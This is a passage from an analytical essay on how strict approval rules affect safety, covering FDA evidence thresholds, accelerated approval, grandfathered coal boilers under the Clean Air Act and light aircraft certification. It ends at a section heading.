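Peltzman judged the 1962 law as a whole. One can also examine a single requirement within it, such as how convincing a trial's result must be. By convention, companies design trials so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what limit on that chance would minimize the expected harm to patients. An earlier version with the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), sets out the method in full.

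In a trial, *n* patients receive the drug and *n* others receive a placebo or existing treatment. Statisticians turn the difference between the groups into a score, and the regulator approves the drug if the score is above a threshold, *λ*. A useless drug scores 0 on average and a working drug scores *m*, but individual results vary by chance around these averages. A useless drug passes with probability Φ(−*λ*) and a working drug fails with probability Φ(*λ* − *m*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising the threshold reduces the chance of approving a useless drug but increases the chance of rejecting a working one. A bigger trial increases *m*, which makes the two kinds of drug easier to tell apart.

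The next step is to attach a harm to each error. Suppose *N* people have the disease. If the regulator approves a useless drug, each of them suffers side effects of size *c*<sub>1</sub>. If it rejects a working drug, each goes on suffering the disease, at a cost of *c*<sub>2</sub>. The trial does harm as well. When the drug is useless, *n* patients take it for nothing, and when it works, everyone waits longer for it as the trial gets bigger. The model charges a small fraction *γ* of the disease's total burden (0.004 percent) for each extra patient per group. If half of all drugs tested work, the expected harm is

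½[*N c*<sub>1</sub> Φ(−*λ*) + *n c*<sub>1</sub>] + ½[*N c*<sub>2</sub> Φ(*λ* − *m*) + *n γ N c*<sub>2</sub>]

and the best trial is the combination of *n* and *λ* that makes this as small as possible.

The harms come from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010. For each disease, Montazerhodjat and Lo added deaths to years lived with disability (weighted by how bad the disability is) and divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Side effects of medical treatment score 0.07 on this scale. These are the 2015 results for two cancers:

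| | Pancreatic cancer | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (*c*<sub>2</sub>) | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| People with the disease | 22,670 | 3,709,700 |
| Best trial size, per group | 1,027 | 2,414 |
| Best false-positive limit | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Conventional limit | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Chance that a working drug passes | 98.8% | 98.2% |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. Prostate cancer counts as mild here only because the figure is an average over millions of men, many of whom live with it for years.

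For a trial of a given size, the best bar works out as

*λ* = *m*/2 − ln(*c*<sub>2</sub>/*c*<sub>1</sub>)/*m*

The approval threshold starts halfway between the average scores of useless and working drugs, then moves depending on whether approving a useless drug or rejecting a working one does more harm. In the pancreatic cancer trial, useless drugs average 0 and working drugs average 2.83 (*m*), so the halfway point is 1.42. The disease is about ten times as bad as the side effects, which lowers the threshold to roughly 0.6. A useless drug will score above that about 28 percent of the time.

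If the regulator kept the conventional limit in that same trial, it would approve only 2.5 percent of useless drugs, but it would reject 19 percent of working ones instead of about 1 percent. Under the model's values, wrong decisions would cause nearly five times as much harm.

Montazerhodjat and Lo made the same calculation for 25 leading causes of death. The best limit was looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of them and stricter for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The FDA may therefore be too cautious about some diseases and too lax about others.

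The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. The model counts the whole burden of a disease as the loss from rejecting a working drug, as though the drug would have cured everyone, but few cancer drugs come close to that. If a drug could remove only a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the same equation would give a best limit of about 4 percent, close to the convention. In the other direction, the model assumes that every useless drug has side effects, though some do little harm.

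The calculation also assumes that the share of tested drugs that work stays fixed. But the need for approval discourages companies from submitting weak products, as Carpenter and Ting's model showed, and a regulator that passed 28 percent of useless drugs would attract more of them. The best limit would then be stricter than the calculation suggests. The calculation also counts only health, not what patients and insurers would pay for drugs that do nothing.

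### Drugs approved on weaker evidence

American regulators already accept more false approvals for serious diseases by changing what a trial measures. Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, a company can win approval by showing that a drug affects a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor shrinkage, that probably predicts a real benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Researchers can use these trials to count how often the early evidence was misleading.

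Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the agency had converted 29 to regular approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20. At least nine uses therefore gained regular approval without such evidence, usually because the drug had slowed tumor growth.

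A failure rate like that doesn't prove the standard is too low. If a regulator used the 27.9 percent limit for pancreatic cancer and half the drugs tested worked, about 22 percent of the drugs it approved would be useless, which happens to match the share withdrawn (10 of 46). Accepting so many mistakes makes sense only if someone finds and corrects them fairly quickly.

Withdrawing an ineffective drug can take a long time. Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019. After a long dispute with the maker, the FDA ended the approval in 2023, by which time doctors had been giving the drug to pregnant women for twelve years.

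Early approval has also brought patients some excellent drugs. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Its effect was large enough to show up later in national death statistics. Many patients would have died if a rule had made them wait for survival data.

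Blood counts predicted survival for imatinib, and the early measure failed for Makena, but the FDA could not know either result for certain when it approved the drugs. A confirmatory trial settles whether an early measure predicted the real benefit, but companies often leave such studies unfinished once a drug is on sale, as they did with drugs approved in 2008. That record is the best evidence that approval requirements produce knowledge firms would not otherwise pay for. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still needs the agency's decision.

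Much weak evidence never gets this follow-up. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 study of two decades of adult cancer drug approvals. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints. Regular approval doesn't ordinarily require the company to confirm the benefit afterward.

### Faster reviews and later safety problems

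The FDA also reviews new drugs much faster than it used to, with the median review time falling from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Much of the change followed a 1992 law under which companies pay fees for reviews and the agency commits to deadlines. The fees paid for more reviewers, so the FDA could decide sooner without asking for less evidence.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients earlier. To set an upper limit on the harm from faster review, they counted all the harm from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. That came to about 56,000 years of life, so the gain was larger even on an assumption that heavily favors slower review.

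The deadlines may also have caused safety problems. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, but *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern among 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning or an FDA safety notice. Such problems were about 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved close to a deadline, and 2.2 times as frequent among those with accelerated approval. They were less than half as frequent among drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days.

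The last result probably arises because reviewers can finish quickly when the evidence is clear and run up against the deadline when it is not, rather than because haste makes drugs safer. A fixed deadline looks risky when it forces a decision while reviewers still have doubts, and adding reviewers would reduce that risk more than slowing the process would.

Emergencies can make speed far more valuable. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic analysis, estimates that the accelerated vaccine approvals of 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, because the vaccines helped the whole economy as well as the people who received them. The FDA's latest attempt at speed began in 2025, when its commissioner, Marty Makary, started offering reviews of about a month for drugs that served national priorities. According to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response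 letter disclosures*, the agency quietly shelved the program in November 2026.

### One trial or two

For decades after 1962, the FDA read the law as requiring at least two good trials. Makary and Vinay Prasad, then a senior FDA official, announced in February 2026 that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. That evidence could come from laboratory science, related drugs or patient records. A main trial can take years and, by the estimate they cite, costs $30 million to $150 million.

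Prasad and Makary concede that two trials screen out useless drugs better than one. A useless drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of passing one trial and only about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two. They argue that this extra screening mattered more when companies tested substances without knowing how they worked, whereas today a company can often show that its drug hits the intended target in the body. They add that a second trial does not correct a bad design, since both trials can mislead if they compare the drug with a treatment that doctors have stopped using.

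A second trial is more useful when fewer of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose a trial detects 90 percent of working drugs. If half the candidates work, fewer than 3 percent of those that pass one trial will be useless, so a second trial can screen out few more. If only 5 percent work, about 35 percent of those that pass will be useless, and a second trial would reduce that to between 1 and 2 percent. In both cases, requiring two successes would raise the share of working drugs rejected from 10 percent to 19 percent. Two trials therefore make sense for a drug with a poorly understood mechanism in a field where most candidates fail, and much less sense for the fifth drug in a proven family.

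The announcement changed less than it seemed to. Roughly 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs approved over the previous five years had relied on a single study, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals had most often relied on one supporting study since 2017. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center for more than 20 years, supported the change and expected it to matter mainly for common diseases, because the agency was already approving cancer and rare-disease drugs on one trial. A false approval reaches the most people when the disease is common, and such diseases tend to require larger trials under Montazerhodjat and Lo's model.

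The FDA then issued a revised draft of its guidance to companies in June. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains, the draft ties the false-positive limit to the chance, before the trial, that the drug works. When that chance is low, a 2.5 percent limit may be too loose for a single trial. When earlier evidence is strong, the agency may accept a weaker result. The draft also allows for how serious a disease is and whether patients have other treatments. This moves the FDA some way toward the approach Isakov and colleagues recommended, though without their formula.

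Lawyers disagree about whether one trial is now the default. The law firm Arnold & Porter reads the draft that way and thinks the FDA may have to justify asking for a second trial. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) points out that the draft never explicitly endorses such a default and leaves review teams a lot of discretion. By then both officials had left the agency. Makary's acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, wrote that FDA policy appears in the agency's guidance database, and that an earlier journal article by the same two officials was not a statement of policy. Diamantas has since resigned too, effective December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). A company planning a years-long trial has little idea which standard it will face at the end.

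### Why anyone could measure this

Most of this work required many similar products, since five would have been too few to reveal a pattern. Peltzman compared hundreds of drugs from before and after 1962, and Downing and colleagues compared 222 that had gone through much the same process.

The harms can also be counted. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators usually know where to look for a drug's dangers. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and doctors have standard measurements of liver damage and good estimates of how often it occurs. Deaths and hospital admissions leave records. Controlled trials show how many of those harms and recoveries would have happened without the drug. These conditions may not hold for other products that governments might want to approve, including AI models.

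Even for medicines, false rejections are much harder to count than false approvals. Peltzman had to infer his 25 missing drugs a year from a forecast, which economists still cannot check directly.

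## How a stricter approval rule can make people less safe

In Peltzman's study, the lack of new drugs harmed patients by leaving them untreated. A stricter rule can also harm people by leaving them with a more dangerous product than the one they would have bought. If tougher tests raise the price of gas heaters, for example, some households will keep using an old heater with a cracked burner for another winter, and no regulator will inspect it.

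Avoidance means lawfully staying out of an approval process. A household that keeps an old heater breaks no law, and neither does a firm that drops a project because the tests cost too much. Stronger enforcement therefore does little to reduce avoidance.

### How people avoid approval

Stricter approval rules probably make people less safe most often by keeping old products in service. Approval usually applies only to new products. A stricter rule raises their price, which makes old ones worth more and gives owners a reason to repair what they would otherwise scrap. With cars, economists call this the Gruenspecht effect, after Howard Gruenspecht, who described it in the early 1980s. Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated that when used cars rise 10 percent in value, owners scrap about 7 percent fewer of them. In their model of fuel economy standards,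 the used car market offsets 13 to 16 percent of the expected fuel savings.

Firms and users can also turn to an exempt category. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber 1983) describes how American law divided what people eat into natural foods, additives, and substances that scientists in the late 1950s generally recognized as safe. A food company could avoid seeking approval for a new additive by choosing an ingredient already recognized as safe. Amateur builders can fly light aircraft as "experimental" without the certification that factory-built planes need. Derivative approval, in which a maker presents a product as a change to one already approved, is similar. The product still goes through the approval process but gets less new testing.

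A firm can also stay out of the market, as with Huber's pesticide, which would earn $19 million but needs $20 million of tests. Whether that makes anyone less safe depends on what farmers spray instead. Huber thought the fixed cost of tests pushed companies toward pesticides that kill almost every insect, because a product aimed at one pest sells too little to cover that cost. A firm may also withdraw a product it already sells if a new requirement would cost more than the remaining sales are worth.

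### When avoidance outweighs the gain

A simple model shows how much avoidance a requirement can tolerate. Suppose a share *q* of all use is of approved products, which carry a risk *a*. The rest is of unapproved or older products, which carry a higher risk *b*. A new requirement cuts *a* by *d*, but it also moves a share *s* of all use out of the approved group. The average risk before the change is

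*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

and afterward it is

(*q* − *s*)(*a* − *d*) + (1 − *q* + *s*)*b*

The average falls, and safety improves, only if

(*q* − *s*)*d* > *s*(*b* − *a*)

The left side is the gain to people who stay with approved products, and the right side is the loss to people who switch to riskier ones or never buy the approved product they otherwise would have.

In this invented example, approved products account for 60 percent of use (*q* = 0.6). Approved products kill 10 users per million each year, and unapproved products kill 20. The stricter requirement would prevent 1 of the 10 deaths. Before it takes effect, the average risk is 14 deaths per million users each year.

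| Share of all use that moves (*s*) | New average risk | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.03 | 13.7 | −0.3 |
| 0.055 | 14.0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 14.5 | +0.5 |

The rule does net harm once *s* passes about 0.055, which is roughly one in eleven of the people who were using approved products. In general, this fraction is *d*/(*b* − *a* + *d*). It does not depend on *q*, so a regulator can estimate it without knowing how much of the market is already outside the approval process.

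The fewer deaths a requirement prevents, the fewer users it has to drive away before it does net harm. If the new rule prevented only 0.1 deaths per million instead of 1, losing one user in a hundred would be enough. Regulators tend to deal with the largest dangers first, so later requirements usually have a smaller *d*, and the gap between approved products and the rest is wider by then. However, how many people leave depends mostly on the price. The second laboratory in the gas heater example cost the most and prevented the least, so a requirement like it could easily do net harm.

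This argument holds only if *b* is higher than *a*. If people respond to a stricter rule by switching to something safer, avoidance improves safety. If they give up the activity, they lose both its benefits and its risks. The model also describes a single moment, so it doesn't account for old products wearing out, which may take fifteen years for a car and can take half a century for a power plant.

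### Huber, Mendeloff and Sunstein

Huber thought Congress had built this problem into American law by being harder on new risks than on old ones. New drugs, pesticides and reactors needed approval, which he called screening, and the agency could refuse them simply because nobody knew enough about their risks. For old risks, Congress mostly told agencies to set standards. The agency had to prove the danger, and the courts would throw out a standard that lacked evidence. Delay cost the maker of a new product money but saved money for the owner of an old one.

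Cost also mattered more when the risk was old. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a limit on cotton dust that the government estimated would leave 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease. The law required workplace standards to be "feasible", which the Court took to mean that they must not threaten the industry as a whole. The NRC had no comparable duty to consider economic damage when it refused to license a reactor. Huber concluded that strict screening drives people back toward "old and common killers", such as coal power.

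He proposed letting regulators compare a new product with whatever it would replace. The FDA could not approve the sweetener aspartame just because it was safer than saccharin. It banned a type of plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leaked into the drink, and the law did not let it consider that exploding glass bottles had injured tens of thousands of Americans a year.

Huber is convincing about the unequal treatment but less so about its results, because he simply asserted that new products are "almost uniformly safer" than the ones they replace. Massengill's elixir was a new product that replaced tablets patients had taken safely. A regulator needs some tests to find out whether *b* is higher than *a*, and those tests are part of what deters firms.

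In *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981), Mendeloff argued that an agency with a fixed staff writes fewer standards when each one is very strict, because strict standards take more evidence to defend and attract more lawsuits. He compared one new standard a year that cuts exposure to a chemical by 95 percent with five that each cut exposure to a different chemical by 50 percent. If each chemical kills 100 people a year and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, the strict standard prevents 95 deaths a year and the five looser ones prevent 250. The looser standards would probably also cost less per life saved, since the last part of a reduction tends to be the most expensive.

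As evidence, he noted that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had issued rules on 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding. It had not addressed more than 30 other limits that government researchers had recommended. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was supposed to control hazardous air pollutants with "an ample margin of safety", whatever the cost, but it had regulated four. After scientists found that vinyl chloride caused cancer in people, the EPA took almost three years to set a standard, partly because a literal reading of the law might have closed the industries involved.

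Mendeloff admitted that his evidence was much weaker than his logic, and other explanations fit the same counts. A statement published by the Senate HELP Committee, which handles health and labor law, attributes OSHA's slowness to the extra analyses that later laws and presidents required. It cites congressional auditors' calculation that an OSHA standard takes almost eight years on average.

American chemicals law is a harder case for Mendeloff, because the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did require the EPA to consider the burden of its rules. According to Mondaq's *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, the agency issued only one final, enforceable rule on an existing chemical in 40 years under the Act's main power. NR&E (2026), a magazine for environmental lawyers, traces much of this inaction to a 1991 court decision that struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges held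 that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures, and that it had to evaluate the toxicity of the products that would replace asbestos. Huber had proposed comparing substitutes as a remedy, but here the EPA had to make the comparison before it could act against an old product, so asbestos stayed on sale.

In *Paradoxes of the Regulatory State* (1990), the law professor Cass Sunstein treated both arguments as cases of self-defeating regulation, which brings about the opposite of its purpose. He added that firms required to use the best available technology have little reason to improve it, because a company that invents a better filter may have to buy it for every plant it owns. Sunstein still thought governments should regulate. He blamed legislators for ignoring how firms and agencies would respond, and he preferred pollution charges and tradable permits to rules that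 dictate the technology.

### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

Coal power provides the best-measured test of these arguments. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited how much sulfur dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs, new coal boilers could emit. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires owners to get a permit before building a large boiler or substantially modifying an old one. A new boiler at a power station had to cut its sulfur dioxide by up to 90 percent, which in practice required a scrubber to remove the gas from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites government estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install. Between 2002 and 2014, a permit for a new coal boiler took 496 days on average. Boilers that were already running needed neither a scrubber nor a permit.

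Congress expected the exemption to matter less over time as old plants closed. Lawmakers thought a coal boiler lasted about 30 years, and Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close in the next 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 percent of the boilers active in 1977 were still in use in 2018. By the late 1980s, some of Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. Instead of scrapping them, Duke replaced parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

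Old boilers might have lasted for other reasons, such as cheap coal or better maintenance. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* used records of 1,238 coal boilers at 429 plants from 1985 to 2017 to isolate the effect of the exemption. It compared exempt boilers with covered ones, allowing for age, size, state pollution limits, the price of emission permits and conditions in the local electricity market. The final version of the study (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) found that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours (48 days) a year.

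The two numbers imply that about 4 percent of boilers would retire each year without the exemption and 1.6 percent with it. At those rates, 44 percent of boilers would still be running after 20 years without the exemption, compared with 72 percent with it.

These results depend heavily on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, exempt boilers ran less and retired more often than covered ones, as expected of older machines. When Bialek and colleagues looked only at boilers that entered service between 1972 and 1994, which are more alike, the effects were in the same direction but smaller. They argue that newer boilers had better technology, which would make the true effect on retirement larger than their estimate.

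The harm to public health is much less certain. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, while the figure in the 2022 version was up to $65 billion. Both estimates compare the actual law with one that also covered old boilers. They do not show that the air would have been cleaner if Congress had exempted new boilers or regulated them less strictly, which a critic of strict rules needs to show.

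Heutel (2010) came closer to that question in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*. He modeled an owner who decides each year whether to scrap a boiler, what to replace it with and whether to clean up its emissions. He fitted the model to data from 1985 to 1995, then simulated different rules. When he made the rule for new boilers 10 percent stricter, owners scrapped fewer old ones, as Huber would have predicted. Yet total sulfur dioxide emissions were 10 percent lower after ten years. The new boilers that owners did not build would have burned coal, so going without them did not make the air dirtier. When he loosened the rule by 10 percent, owners built about 50 more coal boilers at first, and emissions ended up 4 percent higher.

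So in Heutel's simulation of power plants, the stricter rule caused avoidance but no net harm, which means avoidance doesn't always cancel a stricter rule's benefit. The car figures also suggest a net benefit, since the standard loses only 13 to 16 percent of its fuel savings. But there is some evidence that a stricter rule can backfire completely. Gruenspecht's early work found that tighter emission limits for new cars would raise pollution in the short term, because people would keep dirtier old cars longer.

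### Covering old products too

One reply to Huber is that the exemption for old plants causes the harm, not the strict standard. Richard Revesz, who also worked on the boiler study, and Jack Lienke argue this in *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016). If old plants had to meet the same limits as new ones, owners would gain nothing by keeping them.

In the model, a rule that also cuts the risk of old products by *e* adds (1 − *q* + *s*)*e* to the left side of the inequality. With *e* = 5 in the earlier example, the rule would do net harm only if it made more than 70 percent of the people using approved products stop using them. Fewer people would stop, too, because the old products would have lost much of their price advantage.

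The estimates for coal are similarly large. When Heutel simulated ending the exemption in 1985, owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year, and sulfur dioxide emissions were about 60 percent lower by 1995. Many owners replaced coal with oil or gas. When he ruled out that option, they fitted scrubbers instead, and emissions still fell by about 55 percent. *Grandfathering and Environmental Comparability* (1998), a study by the consultancy Synapse for state utility regulators, estimated that equal standards would cut sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides by roughly 75 percent without closing many coal units. It also estimated that owners were avoiding about $9 billion a year in control costs.

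Power plants are unusually easy to regulate because there are only a few hundred, they cannot move, and the government already has a list of them. They are also practical to clean up, since in Heutel's estimates a scrubber costs about one-thirtieth as much as a new coal boiler. Old gas heaters would be harder to regulate, because an inspector would have to find them in millions of homes and then persuade the owners to pay. Even the FDA's review of older medicines took about two decades.

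Covering old products can also be expensive. *Impacts of the Clean Air Act on the Power Sector from 1938-1994* examines counties that failed national air quality standards, where local rules did apply to existing plants. Productivity fell substantially, but only at plants built before 1963, when Congress passed the first Clean Air Act. Utilities that built later had expected regulation and designed for it. HSE and the NRC recognize the same difference when they require less of existing reactors than of new ones. This difference justifies a looser standard for old plants, but hardly a complete exemption. By Mendeloff's reasoning, a moderate cut in emissions at every old plant could well prevent more harm than an extreme cut at the few new ones.

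Congress tried to limit the exemption by ending it for any plant that made major modifications, which gave owners a reason not to improve their plants. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced investment in old plants, but detected no effect on efficiency or emissions. An exemption that expires on a fixed date would avoid this problem, because owners lose it whether or not they improve the plant.

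Other rules eventually reached the old boilers. From 1995 the largest ones needed a tradable permit for every ton of sulfur dioxide, whatever their age, and Bialek and colleagues found that strict state limits also reduced the advantage of being exempt. In their 2022 results, the extra running hours were no longer statistically detectable after about 2010. But the process was slow. According to Power Magazine, in 2005 the federal government issued a stricter rule on pollution that crosses state lines. It lost a court challenge to the rule in 2008, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the replacement until 2014.

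Governments can also undo the benefit by keeping old plants open. Sulfur dioxide from American coal plants rose from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025, according to E&E News' *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power*, while the Trump administration was forcing some plants to run past their planned retirement. *Coal Power Plant Air Pollution Linked to Over 6,600 Premature Deaths* (2026), by the campaign group CATF, estimates the annual damage from coal plant pollution at more than $100 billion. That figure covers all the plants studied, so it is little help in judging how much harm the exemption causes.

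Stricter rules for older pesticides may not bring Huber's pesticide to market either, because its tests would still cost $20 million. The maker would launch it only if those rules added more than $1 million to its earnings, or if the regulator found a cheaper test that detected the same dangers.

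## Light aircraft, where certification priced out safety equipment

Owners of small American airplanes faced much the same problem as the pesticide maker, but in their case the tests priced out safety equipment. In the early 2010s, an instrument that warns pilots of the most common kind of fatal accident cost about ten times as much in a certified airplane as in a home-built one. The FAA eventually accepted that its rules were partly to blame and has spent the past decade changing them.

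A company ordinarily needs a type certificate before it can build a new airplane design for the American market. The certificate is the FAA's finding that the design meets the agency's airworthiness standards. Changes also need approval, and *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two routes. The holder of a type certificate can apply to amend it, while anyone who wants to modify airplanes already in service can apply for a supplemental type certificate. An electronics company that sells a cockpit display for old airplanes may therefore need FAA approval even if it has never built an airplane.

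Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations sets the standards for small airplanes, from two-seat trainers to small jets, with up to 19 passenger seats and a weight of up to 19,000 pounds.

### Why a $600 instrument cost $6,000

Until 2017, Part 23 mostly prescribed how to design an airplane, with requirements that depended largely on the airplane's weight and engine type. In *Updating The Rules*, Baldwin (2013) explains that dividing airplanes this way made sense in 1965, when small ones were slow and simple and bigger ones were faster and more complex. Later, small turbine engines, composite materials and light electronics produced airplanes that were both light and fast. The FAA tightened Part 23 to deal with them, often borrowing from the standards for airliners (FAA, 2016). Some of the tougher requirements also applied to slow, simple airplanes, which the agency had not intended.

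When new equipment did not match the design the rules were written for, an inspector could not approve it just by checking that it worked. The FAA had to write a special condition for it, grant an exemption, or find that it was as safe as what the rule required. Baldwin reports that special conditions could take years, by which time better technology had often appeared. Companies told an FAA advisory committee that they could limit their business risk only by avoiding novel designs.

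*Better equipment for less*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, gives crash protection as an example. Part 23's detailed seat requirements gave designers a reason to drop safer ideas that did not fit the rules.

The best-known example is the angle-of-attack indicator. A wing stalls, abruptly losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The indicator shows the pilot how close the wing is to that angle. Stalls often happen during the turn toward the runway, when the airplane is too low to recover. Greg Bowles, who worked for the aircraft makers' trade association and chaired the FAA's advisory committee, told Baldwin that one indicator cost $500 to $600 for a home-built airplane and $5,000 to $6,000 for a certified one. He called the difference "purely a bureaucratic cost".

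AOPA's *Life-saving revisions to certification rules gain traction* gives similar figures, about $800 versus ten times as much. Both sets of figures come from groups that were lobbying for looser rules. Both also compare the price of a part with the price of a certified installation, so some of the gap may be mechanics' labor. But a large gap is plausible, because so few people buy airplane instruments that each sale has to cover a large share of the approval cost.

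### What pilots did instead

Many owners kept flying the airplanes they had. AOPA put the average age of the light aircraft fleet at about 40 years in the early 2010s, and many of those airplanes still had their original technology. Certification was not the only reason. Baldwin notes that the number of active pilots had been falling by about 10,000 a year for 15 years, which would have hurt sales of new airplanes under any rules.

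Other pilots carried uncertified devices aboard, especially handheld GPS units, which they attached to the window with suction cups and plugged into the cigarette lighter socket. Baldwin found no evidence that the trailing wires had caused accidents, but the devices could be distracting. One experienced instructor knew pilots who had failed flight tests because they were fiddling with equipment on their laps.

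A third group built their own airplanes. The FAA registers these as experimental aircraft, which don't have to meet any design standard, but it restricts where and how owners may fly them until they finish a period of testing. Most builders today start from a kit. The United States had nearly 33,000 amateur-built aircraft by 2012, and the number was growing, according to *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012), a study by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

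Bowles used handheld GPS as evidence that cheap, uncertified equipment saves lives. Some units warn of high ground, which should help prevent controlled flight into terrain, where a pilot unknowingly flies a working airplane into the ground. The business aviation association NBAA (2012) reported that the devices had brought such crashes down from the second most common cause of fatal accidents to the fifth. A year later, Bowles told Baldwin that these crashes had dropped out of the top ten in 2012.

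That probably overstates the change. FAA's *GA Fleet Modernization* (2018) still ranks flight into terrain second among the causes of accidents from 2001 to 2016. Accidents in the early years could explain the high ranking, and the two rankings may not count the same accidents, but the FAA's ranking fits a moderate decline better than a near disappearance. A cause can also fall in a ranking because other causes became more common.

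Handheld GPS units probably prevented some deaths, but nobody has shown how much of the decline in crashes came from them. AOPA shows that crashes fell as the units became popular, but it does not compare pilots who carried them with similar pilots who did not. Certified GPS also contributed, though Bowles thought its share was small. In support of the claim for handheld units, the head of the FAA's small airplane office also credited them, and airliners had far fewer such crashes after terrain warning systems became mandatory.

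GPS is an awkward example for critics of certification, because pilots could carry portable units aboard under the old rules. Those rules did more harm with equipment that has to be installed in the airplane, such as autopilots.

### Are uncertified aircraft more dangerous?

Amateur-built aircraft were nearly 10 percent of the American light aircraft fleet in 2011, but they had about 15 percent of the accidents and 21 percent of the fatal ones, according to the NTSB. On those figures, an amateur-built aircraft was roughly 2.4 times as likely as other light aircraft to have a fatal accident that year. The difference in risk per flight hour would be larger if amateur-built aircraft flew fewer hours than the others.

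Light-sport aircraft are a middle category between home-built and certified airplanes. Since 2004, companies have been able to sell these small factory-built airplanes without a type certificate by declaring that they meet an industry standard. The FAA (2023) compared fatal accident rates among airplanes with one piston engine and fixed landing gear, and found that since 2011 the rate for light-sport aircraft had been between the rates for home-built and certified airplanes.

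The size of the gaps is less certain. Dourado's *Personal aviation is about to get interesting* reads the FAA's data as showing that home-built aircraft were about twice as deadly per hour as light-sport aircraft in most years. Flying's *LSA Safety Picture Emerging* reported preliminary data in which light-sport aircraft had more than double the fatal accident rate of Part 23 airplanes. Aviation Consumer's *LSA Accident Review* calculated 1.6 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for light-sport aircraft and 0.93 for all light aviation, a difference it called marginal because there were so few accidents.

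None of these comparisons isolates the effect of certification, because the pilots and the flying differ too. The NTSB found that pilots in home-built accidents had at least as much total experience as other pilots, but appreciably less in the type of aircraft they were flying. A thesis on 2002 to 2004, cited in Hoeltken's *The 10,000 Hour Flight Test Programme*, found that more than 1 percent of home-built aircraft had an accident on their first flight, and 3.3 percent within their first 40 hours. Owners of certified airplanes, unlike those of home-builts, never have to make the first flight. Amateur workmanship also matters, and a company selling finished airplanes without a type certificate would have less of that problem.

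The light-sport accident rates are also hard to interpret. Flying magazine reported that experienced pilots moving down from larger aircraft had more fatal accidents than newly trained light-sport pilots, and that over half of fatal light-sport accidents involved loss of control. Training in the particular airplane might prevent some of those deaths without a change to certification. The rates are good evidence that people who leave certified airplanes take up a riskier kind of flying, but they do not measure how much of the extra risk a type certificate would remove.

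### Matching the requirements to the risk

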